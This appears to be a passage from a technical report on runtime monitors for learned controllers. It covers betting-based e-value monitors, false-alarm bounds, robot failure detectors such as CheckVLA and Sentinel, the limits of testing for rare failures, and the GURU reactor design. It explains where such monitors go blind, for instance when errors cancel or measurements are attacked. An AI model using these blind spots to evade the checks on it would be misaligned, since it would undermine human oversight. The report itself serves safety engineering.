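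The experiment compared each faulty model with four references, for a total of 64 comparisons, and ran each comparison five times, with up to 1,000 steps per run. The table gives the average number of steps before a verdict, from the fastest chain to the slowest.

| Reference | Noisy model | Inverted model |
|---|---|---|
| The true chain | 71 to 105, with 3 chains undecided | 29 to 52 |
| "Expert": the average of the true chain and the uniform guess below | 73 to 540 | 29 to 51 |
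| Equal probability for each possible next state | 113 to 351 | 33 to 54 |
| Equal probability for every state in the chain | 63 to 562, with 1 chain undecided | 41 to 78 |

The monitor reached a verdict in 60 of the 64 comparisons and never ranked a faulty model above the true chain. Three of the four undecided cases compared the true chain with a noisy model. The monitor had probably not run long enough to detect such small differences, as in the wet-road example.

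The inverted models were detected quickly because inversion is an extreme fault. If a state leads to its ordinary successor with probability 0.99 and to a restart with probability 0.01, inversion gives the ordinary successor a probability of 0.01. The faulty model therefore puts most of the probability on the wrong outcome at nearly every step. Even a reference that guessed uniformly among all the states predicted better. Faults in a deployed controller are likely to be subtler and take longer to detect.

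The monitor needs little computing power. On a laptop chip, one update took about 0.20 milliseconds with 10 possible outcomes and 0.26 milliseconds with a million, while the vehicle has 100 milliseconds per step. The basic and differential monitors store only three numbers, however long they run. A weighted monitor needs more memory if its weights depend on the whole history, but not if they depend only on the current state and transition.

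All four references in these tests give probabilities, so the tests do not compare a model's predictions with a deterministic reference, although the theorem covers that case.

### Foundation-model controllers

No published work appears to apply these monitors to a foundation-model controller. The theorem would still apply, since it makes no assumption about how a model produces its predictions. In practice, though, the monitor needs a probability for every possible next state, and most robot models output only actions. The monitor also needs to observe the state, while a robot has camera images. Engineers could add a separate predictor and monitor a few measurable quantities, such as the distance to the obstacle.

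Robotics researchers have built simpler monitors that compare predictions with outcomes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several that rely on a world model, a network trained to predict what a robot will observe next. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor closest to this report's subject. The robot runs on a stochastic vision-language-action model that commits to a chunk of several actions at a time. If an object slips from the gripper partway through a chunk, the robot continues as though it were still holding the object.

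CheckVLA adds a world model whose weights stay fixed while the robot works. The model uses the latest camera observation and the remaining actions in the current chunk to predict a numerical summary of the next few images. This prediction is a deterministic reference for the stochastic controller. As each new image arrives, the monitor measures how far its summary is from the prediction. One large difference may only mean that something blocked the camera, so a small network checks whether differences persist or grow and estimates the risk. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the controller rewrites the rest of the chunk.

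CheckVLA treats the reference as a description of what should happen if the plan is working, not as a competitor or the hypothesis under test. A large deviation from the reference can come from a slipped object or from an error in the world model. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using successful episodes, so that the monitor intervenes in at most 5% of them.

In simulated household tasks, the monitor caught 77.9% of failures in time. A version that was not given the robot's upcoming actions caught 48.6%. The robot completed 36.1% of its tasks with the full system, compared with 27.6% when it replanned about as often but at regular intervals. Better timing of the interventions accounted for 3.9 of these 8.5 percentage points, and the rest came from how the system rewrites actions and from an added memory.

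The 5% limit applies only to the first intervention in an episode that would have succeeded anyway, and only if conditions resemble those of the calibration episodes. It does not limit how many failures the monitor misses or make the rewritten actions safe.

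## Deciding when a poor record should raise an alarm

Every monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. CheckVLA, for example, interrupts the robot when its risk estimate crosses a threshold. If the rule is too sensitive, the monitor keeps stopping healthy vehicles and operators learn to ignore it, but a rule that is not sensitive enough lets a vehicle with bad brakes keep driving. Engineers usually start by limiting the false-alarm probability, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm even though its assumed model is correct. They then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay, the number of steps between the start of a fault and the alarm.

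### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Like an ordinary confidence interval, an ordinary significance test is valid only if the engineer picks the number of observations in advance and runs the test once. If a monitor repeats a standard 5% test after every observation to check whether an average differs from zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second would run 1,000 tests in 100 seconds, so more than half of all healthy vehicles would raise a false alarm within two minutes.

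The engineer could divide the 5% among the tests, allowing each of 1,000 tests a false-alarm chance of 0.005%. This works, but each test then needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and a monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide by. Confidence sequences solve the problem for a running average, and testing by betting solves it for alarms.

### Betting against the assumed model

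The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the assumed model is wrong. Before each step it stakes everything it has and announces a payoff $e(x)\ge 0$ for every possible outcome $x$. If $x$ occurs, the monitor multiplies its wealth by $e(x)$. After $t$ steps its wealth is

$$W_t=e_1(x_1)\times e_2(x_2)\times\dots\times e_t(x_t)$$

A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution $p$ that the assumed model allows:

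$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}[e(X)]\le 1$$

The monitor may base each bet on everything that has happened so far, as long as the bet is fair. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability that the engineer will accept. With $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 20.

The limit on false alarms follows from Ville's inequality, which also limited the crash probability in the vehicle's certificate $B$. If the assumed model is correct, fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth. The quantity $\alpha W_t$ therefore behaves like $B$: it is never negative, it does not increase on average, and it reaches 1 when the monitor raises an alarm. It starts at $\alpha$, so

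$$\Pr(\text{the wealth ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

The bound covers the whole run, however long it lasts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) contrasts Ville's inequality with the simpler Markov inequality, which gives the same bound at only a single moment.

The constant bet $e(x)=1$ is also fair, but it never raises an alarm, so the bound says nothing about detection. Detection depends on how fast the wealth grows when the model is wrong. The logarithm of the wealth is a sum with one term per step, so if outcomes really follow a distribution $q^*$, it increases on average by

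$$g=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q^*}[\log e(X)]$$

If this growth rate is positive, the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ after about

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{g}\ \text{steps}$$

The "windy line" of Kurečka and colleagues gives a simple case. The assumed model says that an agent told to move right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but wind raises the true probability to 0.95. The monitor bets on success, with a payoff of 1.1 if the agent moves right and 0.4 if it slips left. The bet is fair because even the most favourable plausible model gives an expected payoff of only

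$$0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995$$

In the wind, the growth rate is

$$0.95\log 1.1+0.05\log 0.4\approx0.045$$

If the agent always tries to move right, the wealth reaches 20 after about $(\log 20)/0.045\approx 67$ steps. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes false alarms 50 times rarer but raises the delay only to about 154 steps, because the delay is proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$.

A bet with a high expected payoff can still fail to raise an alarm. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12. But the first slip comes after about 20 steps on average and permanently reduces the wealth to zero. The best bet divides the true probability of each outcome by the closest probability that the model allows. Here it pays 0.95/0.85 for success and 0.05/0.15 for a slip, and it reaches the threshold after about 59 steps.

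For the vehicle, the outcome could be whether the brakes slow it as much as commanded. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a similar outcome for a robot: whether the robot ends a step closer to an obstacle than predicted. Suppose the engineers allow for weak braking on up to 2% of steps, but on the wet road it happens on 10%. A bet that pays 5 for weak braking and 0.918 otherwise is fair and has a growth rate of about 0.084. It raises an alarm after about 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds. The differential monitor needed about 4,550 steps on the same road, but it was testing whether the foundation model predicts better than the reference, which is harder to determine.

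### Faults that begin later

These delays assume that the fault is present from the first step. If the brakes work well for an hour and then fail, the monitor may have lost most of its wealth before they fail. Suppose the windy line has no wind at first, so that moves to the right succeed with probability 0.75. The bet that pays 1.1 or 0.4 then loses money, and after 100 steps the wealth has typically fallen to about one seven-millionth. If the wind starts then, the monitor needs about 420 more steps, instead of 67, to reach a wealth of 20.

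Kurečka and colleagues point out that any betting monitor can be turned into an e-detector, which avoids this problem. One version starts a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step and adds up the wealth of all the bettors, so some bettor has only just started whenever the fault begins. The guarantee about false alarms is weaker, because the engineer can set a minimum for the average time before the first one but can no longer limit the chance of ever having one. For an average of at least an hour at ten steps a second, the threshold has to be 36,000, and the bet above then takes up to about 235 steps to detect the wind.

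### What the monitor should observe

The monitor has to learn good bets while it runs, because an engineer who knew the true dynamics and could work out the best bet would not need a monitor. How quickly it learns depends on what it observes. Kurečka and colleagues tested this on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time. The wind lowers the success rate of those moves to 0.55. This is as far outside the allowed range as the 0.95 success rate of moves to the right, but a gap of the same size is harder to detect when the probability is near one half, so each move to the left gives less evidence.

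| What the monitor uses to choose its bets | Average steps to an alarm | With the best setting fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics | 130 | |
| The coordinates of the current and next cells | 350 | 175 |
| How well the outcome matched the prediction (Brier score) | 1,200 | 650 |
| A separate estimate for every transition | 2,100 | |

The monitor that estimates every transition separately could eventually place the best bets, but it has to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. The score-based monitor, which Kurečka and colleagues adapted from the work of Henzinger and colleagues, combines evidence from all the cells and has very little to learn. Its bets are weaker because it observes only the probability the model assigned to each outcome, not whether the agent went left or right. The coordinates add the direction and still let the monitor combine evidence across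 cells.

Score-based bets can also fail completely. Suppose the agent chooses left and right equally often. The model's central estimate is that a move succeeds with probability 0.75, so a success has a Brier score of 0.125 and a slip has a score of 1.125. The expected scores are:

| | Probability of a slip | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts, either direction | 0.25 | 0.375 |
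| Moving right in the wind | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Moving left in the wind | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| Average of both directions in the wind | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The model is wrong by 20 percentage points on every move, but the two errors cancel and the average score is exactly what the model predicts. A bet that depends only on the score therefore gains nothing on average, and the monitor will not detect the fault however long it runs. The same could happen with the vehicle if its equation of motion predicted too little braking uphill and too much downhill. A monitor that also recorded the slope of the road could bet that braking downhill would be weaker than predicted, and so detect the error.

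Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any monitor with a valid false-alarm bound, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early on every run. The theorem covers models that describe the plausible probabilities with linear limits, such as intervals. Using a betting monitor therefore need not delay the alarm, but the engineer has to choose carefully what the monitor observes and which bets it can make.

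Their own design runs 300 bettors side by side, each with a different rule for turning observations into bets, and averages their wealth, which keeps the combined bet fair because each individual bet is fair. Bettors with good rules soon hold most of the wealth, so the monitor learns without anyone picking a rule in advance. If only one of the 300 does well, its wealth has to grow 6,000-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about three times as long.

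Kurečka and colleagues evaluated this design on 925 cases in 23 environments. Eighteen were Markov chains from the PRISM benchmarks, and five were grids or lines with wind. Each case paired an environment with a faulty or correct model, and the monitors watched 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In all 148 cases where the assumed model was correct, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 5% limit.

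Of the 210,221 runs in which a monitor that knew the true dynamics raised an alarm, the mixture of 300 bettors missed 5.0%, score-based bets missed 15.8%, and separate estimates for every transition missed 21.5%. In the windy environments, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of faults that the mixture detected. These results are encouraging, but every environment had a finite list of states that the monitor observed exactly. A monitor for a robot with cameras would have neither advantage, and someone still has to guess which features will reveal a fault that nobody has seen yet.

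### Why the assumed model should be a set

The windy-line model allows any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. A single value would make the monitor useless. Engineers estimate probabilities from limited data, so the value would almost certainly be slightly wrong, and a monitor that runs long enough will raise an alarm over the error. If the model uses 0.75 and the true probability is 0.76, a difference that probably doesn't matter, the best bet reaches a wealth of 20 and triggers the alarm after about 11,000 steps, or under 19 minutes at ten steps a second.

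A robust Markov model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead. Bets must be fair for every probability in the range, and the real probability may change from step to step within the range without breaking the assumption. An alarm then means that no model in the set defined by these ranges fits. The monitor cannot detect a change that stays within the range, such as a fall in the success rate from 0.75 to 0.66, so any safety proof has to hold for the whole set.

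In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) show how to learn such sets from simulation. They use physics to decide which transitions are possible and give each one a starting interval. They then count how often each transition occurs in simulated runs and shift the ends of its interval towards the observed frequency. Intervals already based on many observations move less. After each round, they test where the model still gives poor risk estimates and concentrate the next round on those parts.

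The monitor estimates the risk of a safety violation in the next few steps, such as a landing plane coming too close to a vehicle on the runway. It computes this risk under every model in the set and reports the highest, so if the estimates range from 10% to 30%, it reports 30%. This errs toward overestimating the risk, provided the true model is in the set. The method is proven to converge only as the amount of data grows without limit, so after any finite number of runs an interval may still exclude the true value.

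Engineers can also test a safety certificate directly. The vehicle's certificate requires that its measure of danger never increase on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that collects evidence that such conditions are violated while the system runs. If the conditions hold, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm stays below a chosen limit. No bound has been proved on how reliably it detects a broken certificate, so that has to be assessed by experiment.

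### When the false-alarm bound does not apply

Some betting monitors need no model of the system. They compare each new error with recent ones and bet that the errors are changing. Their false-alarm bound assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested such a monitor on a system that corrects the forecasts of time-series foundation models.

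The tests used real data on electricity, traffic and weather, with no added faults. If the errors had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of alarms to about seven in 135 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in every run. The same code raised at most one alarm in 60 runs on exchangeable artificial scores, so a bug in the code did not cause the alarms.

The alarms on real data were correct in a narrow sense, because the errors were not exchangeable and the data may have drifted. But Han and Qu also ran the full system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The system adapts to its own past errors, and this alone was enough to make the errors non-exchangeable. Each alarm also made the system adapt more aggressively, which increased the forecast error twelvefold during one disturbance in the weather data.

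A vehicle's errors depend on one another too, because each step starts where the last one ended. The monitors of Kurečka and colleagues allow for this dependence. They test the model's prediction given everything that has happened so far and do not assume exchangeability, but they do assume that the set of models contains the true one. Han and Qu's advice to run the finished program on data known to satisfy its assumptions, and to publish the raw number of alarms, applies to both kinds of monitor.

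### Failure detectors for robot policies

Robotics researchers rarely have a probability model of the robot's surroundings, so most of them calibrate alarms on successful runs instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest risk score its detector gave at any moment in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with these, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run crosses the threshold with a probability of at most 1/20, or 5%.

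This method, called conformal prediction, limits the chance of a false alarm in each run, whereas Ville's inequality can limit it over a monitor's whole life. With a 5% limit per run, a robot that completes 100 successful runs a day may have five false alarms a day. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 calibration runs, there is about a 14% chance that the monitor's true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

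*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, an early failure detector for generative robot policies. These policies plan several actions at a time, so successive plans overlap. One part of Sentinel, called STAC, measures how much the action probabilities for the same future moments change from one plan to the next, and raises an alarm when the sum of these changes is unusually large. STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where the robot mostly did the wrong thing consistently. Sentinel therefore also shows a video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress on its task, and the two parts together caught 93% of failures.

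Newer detectors learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads the policy's internal activations and learns which moments distinguish failures from successes, although its training data are labeled only with how each run ended. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that evaluates the current camera image with a predictor that estimates the risk after the proposed actions. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each proposed group of actions before the robot carries it out and has the policy generate another if it looks bad.

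The table uses balanced accuracy for two of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector and test | Result | Time of the alarm | Proved error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, real robot pushing a chair | Caught 10 of 10 failures; interrupted 1 of 10 successful runs | 9.6 seconds into the run on average | False alarms per run, for STAC only |
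| Hide-and-Seek, simulated tasks absent from its training | Balanced accuracy of 83.4% and 89.2% with two policies | Depends on the threshold | False alarms per run |
| ReAP, four simulated settings | Balanced accuracy of 80.0% | 40.5% of the way through the run on average | False alarms per run for each part, if calibrated on whole runs |
| Pre-VLA, recorded simulated actions | Caught 98.0% of invalid action groups; rejected 4.9% of valid ones | Before the action, after a check of about 184 ms | None |

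No detector in the table has a proved bound on missed failures. Agia and colleagues explain that such a bound would require calibration on failed runs too, and would then cover only failures like those. The bounds on false alarms weaken when a system combines detectors. ReAP raises an alarm if either of its parts does, so two parts with a 5% limit each can together produce false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs.

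The limits in these tests are also loose. The ReAP results are averaged over limits from 5% to 25%, and the Hide-and-Seek results over limits from 15% to 25%. That may be tolerable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but a car that braked for no reason on one journey in six would be unacceptable.

The 98% for Pre-VLA mostly measures agreement with another network. Sun and colleagues labelled actions using scores from a learned critic, a network that estimates how much an action helps the task, and lowered the scores of actions shortly before a failure. An action labelled invalid is therefore not necessarily one that causes a crash. If the policy proposes five bad groups of actions in a row, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score anyway. The check still raised the average task success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%, while choosing at random among several proposals gave no consistent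 improvement.

There is a trade-off between a detector's accuracy and its speed. In the ReAP tests with the policy π0, a detector called Diff-DAgger raised its alarms 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy of 53.1% was barely better than guessing. With OpenVLA, another detector, FIPER, reached 80.8% but raised its alarms 81% of the way through. These times run from the start of the task and count a missed failure as 100%, so they don't measure detection delay. The surgical-robot study measured that delay by having three people mark when each failure began, and it included computing time in the result.

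Good results in one test often don't carry over to another. STAC's balanced accuracy was 85% on the real robot in its original study, but 49.0% when Park and colleagues tried it with π0 on tasks outside the training set. The false-alarm bound has the same weakness, because it requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced FIPER, states this condition in its proofs.

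*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the condition fails. It tested an established detector, SAFE, on a real robot facing new objects, clutter and different lighting. The measure was the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure and raises no false alarms. With the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while a rule that declares every run a failure scored 0.73. Training and calibrating SAFE on deliberately altered scenes and instructions raised its score to 0.54, still below the rule's score. With another policy, π0-FAST, the same training and calibration raised SAFE's score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

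## What a good average does not show

A monitor's record of no alarms is weak evidence that the controller is safe, mainly because accidents are rare and an average gives every step the same small weight.

### One failure among thousands of good steps

Suppose the differential monitor has compared the foundation model with the equation of motion for 10,000 steps. On the worst possible step, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome and the equation is right, so the score difference is 2. One such error shifts the mean by 2/10,000, or 0.0002. The half-width on the wet road was about 0.0105 at that point, so the model could make 50 such errors before the mean moved by a half-width.

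A loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is easier to interpret. Over an hour of 36,000 steps, an average loss of 0.01 allows 360 total failures if every other step is perfect. It also allows no failures at all, with a loss of 0.01 on each step. Markov's inequality gives what the average does limit. If no loss is negative and the mean is $\bar e$, then for any level $c$

$$\text{share of steps with a loss of at least } c\ \le\ \frac{\bar e}{c}$$

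because a larger share would by itself push the mean above $\bar e$. With an average of 0.01, at most 1% of steps were total failures and at most 2% had a loss of 0.5 or more. To rule out even one total failure in the hour, the average would have to be below 1/36,000, or about 0.00003. Brier scores rarely get that low when outcomes are random. On the wet road, a model with perfect probabilities averages 0.18, which would allow the maximum score of 2 on 9% of steps.

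The order of the failures matters too. In the certificate example, the vehicle travelled at 10 m/s and had 3 m to spare. Each step without braking uses up about 1 m of that margin. Four brake failures scattered over an hour are harmless, but four in a row during that approach cause a collision. If the model predicted full braking each time, the average loss is about 0.0001 in both cases.

Some algorithms do have worst-case guarantees even though they rely on fallible predictions. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey them in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, and their running example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for, say, 100. Suppose the forecast is a season of at least 100 days. Buying on the first day is best if the forecast is right, but costs 100 times as much as renting if the season ends that evening. Buying on day 50 costs 149, including rent. This is 1.49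 times the best possible cost if the forecast is right, and 2.98 times if the season ends on day 50, which is the worst case. This worst-case limit holds however inaccurate the forecaster is, because it comes from the rule about when to buy.

### How much testing a rare failure requires

Engineers could ignore the scores and simply count failures. If a controller fails each trial independently with probability $p$, it passes $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ that makes this probability less than 0.05. The limit is

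$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that failures happen less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a target of one failure in a billion hours leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

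The argument that testing cannot establish such rates goes back to that paper and to another from the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years.

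Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, extrapolating from how fast a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission target requires that probability to be about $3\times10^{-15}$. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

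Littlewood and Strigini instead asked how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. In the simplest version of their formula, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ failure-free hours is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours})=\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

where $b$ expresses the observer's prior belief, measured in hours. The median time to the next failure is $b+t_0$. An observer with no prior belief has $b=0$, so 1,000 good hours give only an even chance of another 1,000. To reach a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer has to start with $b=999{,}000$. The test then contributes almost nothing, because the observer already believed the conclusion.

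A strong prior belief needs its own evidence. A developer's past successes provide little, since even after ten successes in ten projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project only an 11/12 probability of success. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and gave more weight to the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults. Proofs and careful development can directly support a high value for this probability.

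Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program is perfect but has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. After $n$ failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next $n$ hours is at most about 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer with no prior belief. The chance is low partly because a program with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a low rate will probably survive the next $n$ hours too. That much confidence is reasonable for the vehicle's one-line action check, but not for a network with billions of parameters, which nobody expects to be perfect.

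Littlewood and Strigini also acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. They denied that their 1993 paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the claim.

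### Errors in the reference

A reference can be nearly right at every step and still be dangerously wrong over a whole stop. Suppose the vehicle's brakes have worn and now slow it at 3 m/s² instead of 4. During full braking, the equation of motion then mispredicts the next position by half a centimetre. The recorded errors don't accumulate, because each prediction starts from a new measurement. But the lost braking affects the vehicle throughout the stop, so stopping from 10 m/s takes 16.7 m instead of 12.5 m.

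An error of half a centimetre looks negligible, even when the monitor scores predictions against measured outcomes. The monitor therefore also has to score a quantity that matters for stopping, such as the deceleration, where the error is 25% of the expected value, or the predicted position two seconds ahead, which is wrong by 2 m.

The foundation model may also be right when the reference is out of date. A model trained on recent drives could have learned that the brakes have weakened, and a monitor that relies on the old equation would raise an alarm about the better predictor. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in a data centre, where a program that plans database queries picks a slow plan because its estimates predate a change to the database. Given enough time, measured outcomes can show which predictor is right. Until then, the vehicle can slow down whenever the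 two predictions persistently differ, which is sensible whichever one is wrong.

### Mistakes that the model and the reference share

Engineers often train models in simulators, and the simulator may use the same equation of motion as the reference. Both predictors then predict good braking on a wet road. Their score difference is zero at every step, so the differential monitor never reaches a verdict. The basic monitor can still detect the problem because it scores the model against the observed outcome.

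Even this fails if the measurement contains the same error as the prediction. In the earlier example, the speedometer read too high and the equation missed the true position by 7 cm. The monitor could detect this only because it measured the distance separately. If it had calculated the distance from the speedometer, it would have recorded 29.01 m, exactly as the equation predicted.

Adding a second, independently built predictor helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.5%, which is 50 times as often.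 Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that matter.

Experiments with separately written programs found some improvement over a single version. A physics-based predictor and one trained on driving data should differ more than two programs written to the same specification, especially if they use different sensors. Engineers still have no good way to calculate how much this difference lowers the risk of a shared mistake.

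### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Outcomes are rarely missing from a record at random. When the action check rejects a proposal, the vehicle brakes instead, so nobody observes what the proposal would have done. The most dangerous proposals are therefore the least likely to have recorded outcomes.

The cautious solution is to count every missing outcome as a total failure. If 1% of outcomes are missing and the rest have an average loss of 0.002, the true average lies between about 0.002 and 0.012. The upper limit is valid whatever the reason outcomes are missing, but a few missing outcomes can account for most of it.

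Delayed outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose a customer-support agent grants 1,000 refunds a day and fraud takes 30 days to detect. The agent will have granted 30,000 refunds before anyone learns whether the first was a mistake. Zhao and colleagues note that late outcomes are useful for later analysis but can't directly guide a controller while it runs. They suggest quicker substitute measurements, fixed constraints or reversible fallback rules. For example, the company could hold each payment for a few days.

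A monitor's guarantee also holds only if no attacker controls the measurements it relies on. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines this condition.

### Records from other conditions

A controller influences its own score because it chooses the situations it has to predict. For example, a controller that keeps its vehicle parked can predict the vehicle's next position perfectly. Or suppose a model has an average loss of 0.001 on open road and 0.2 near obstacles. If the vehicle spends 1% of its time near obstacles, the model's average loss is about 0.003. If a new route raises that share to 10%, the average rises to about 0.021, roughly seven times as high, although the model has not changed.

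The confidence sequence describes only the mixture of situations that the vehicle met. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, which can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Engineers can keep a separate average for each kind of situation and weight each one by how often they expect that situation in future. Separate averages also reduce the risk that errors in different situations cancel out, as they did for left and right moves on the windy line. But engineers will have no average for a kind of situation the vehicle has never met.

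Past scores don't limit future ones either. Suppose a vehicle drives for ten hours with an average loss of 0.001, and then every prediction fails completely. Its lifetime average takes another five and a half minutes to reach 0.01, and would take longer after a longer good record. Betting monitors that keep starting new bets avoid most of this delay. But if a monitor needs 36 steps to raise an alarm and the vehicle travels 36 m in that time, the alarm comes too late for an obstacle 20 m away.

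After a software update, a good average may no longer hold, since it was measured on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

### The GURU argument

In November 2026, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues argued in *GURU* that the average accuracy of a learned controller is "not admissible as the safety basis". Their company, MSBAI, develops GURU, a system for engineering and operations in which learned models may suggest actions, but fixed rules and validated physics determine which actions are acceptable.

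One application of the argument is a planned controller for a small nuclear reactor that would run without a crew on site. The reactor adjusts its power by rotating drums that either reflect neutrons back into the core or absorb them. A learned model would propose a rotation. Validated physics software would then simulate about 100 variations of it, and the system would discard any proposal that broke a limit, such as the one on fuel temperature.

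Grosvenor and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on the learned model's record. A model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen, and its confidence can be unreliable in the same conditions as its predictions. A design fault is present in every copy of the software, and engineers cannot reliably estimate its probability. Grosvenor and colleagues also want the limits to be "non-compensatory", so that no amount of good performance can make up for breaking one. An average is compensatory because a thousand accurate predictions can offset a disastrous one.

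The point about compensation is the most convincing because it holds no matter how much data engineers collect. The point about design faults is weaker because the physics software and the rules may also contain them. The software and rules are easier to inspect and test than a large network, but their failure probability is also hard to estimate.

The physics software used as the reference also needs a record of accurate predictions. Grosvenor and colleagues compare their reactor software with measurements, including the multiplication factor of a test reactor called HTR-10. This factor is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, and it equals 1 when the chain reaction is steady. The software gave 1.01369, and the measured value was 1.01310. The safety case therefore still depends on comparing predictions with outcomes, but the predictions come from the reference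 software instead of the learned controller. The gate that would reject unsafe proposals is still a design, so there are no measurements yet of how well it works.

### The case for averages

Averages can expose false assumptions that a proof relies on, such as the braking strength in the vehicle's action check. Worn brakes would be hard to detect from a single step. Suppose the distance sensor has a random error of about 5 cm, ten times the half-centimetre discrepancy that the worn brakes cause. Over 400 braking steps, or 40 seconds of braking, the random error in the average falls to 0.25 cm, and the discrepancy starts to become detectable. Averaging therefore helps reveal a small, persistent error, even though it hides a single large failure. This works only if the sensor's errors are unrelated from step to step and are not biased in one direction.

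GURU is designed to disregard the learned model's proposals and fall back on conservative physical limits when the reactor's behaviour departs too far from the model's predictions. In a test on reactor data with artificial faults, a detector built on the same kind of model raised its anomaly score during each disturbance. Grosvenor and colleagues tried four ways of calculating the score from the same network and got markedly different results. Comparing the current state with stored examples of normal operation worked better than using the prediction error.

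A poor braking record can show that the vehicle's proof no longer applies, and the vehicle can then leave more room. A good record supports the assumption of 4 m/s² only for roads like those the vehicle has driven on.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis show that a system can have an excellent average and still have a serious, recurring fault. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

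Waymo's record is strong evidence that it has fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. Humans have about one every five million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower. Waymo has driven almost 20 times that distance with about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58.

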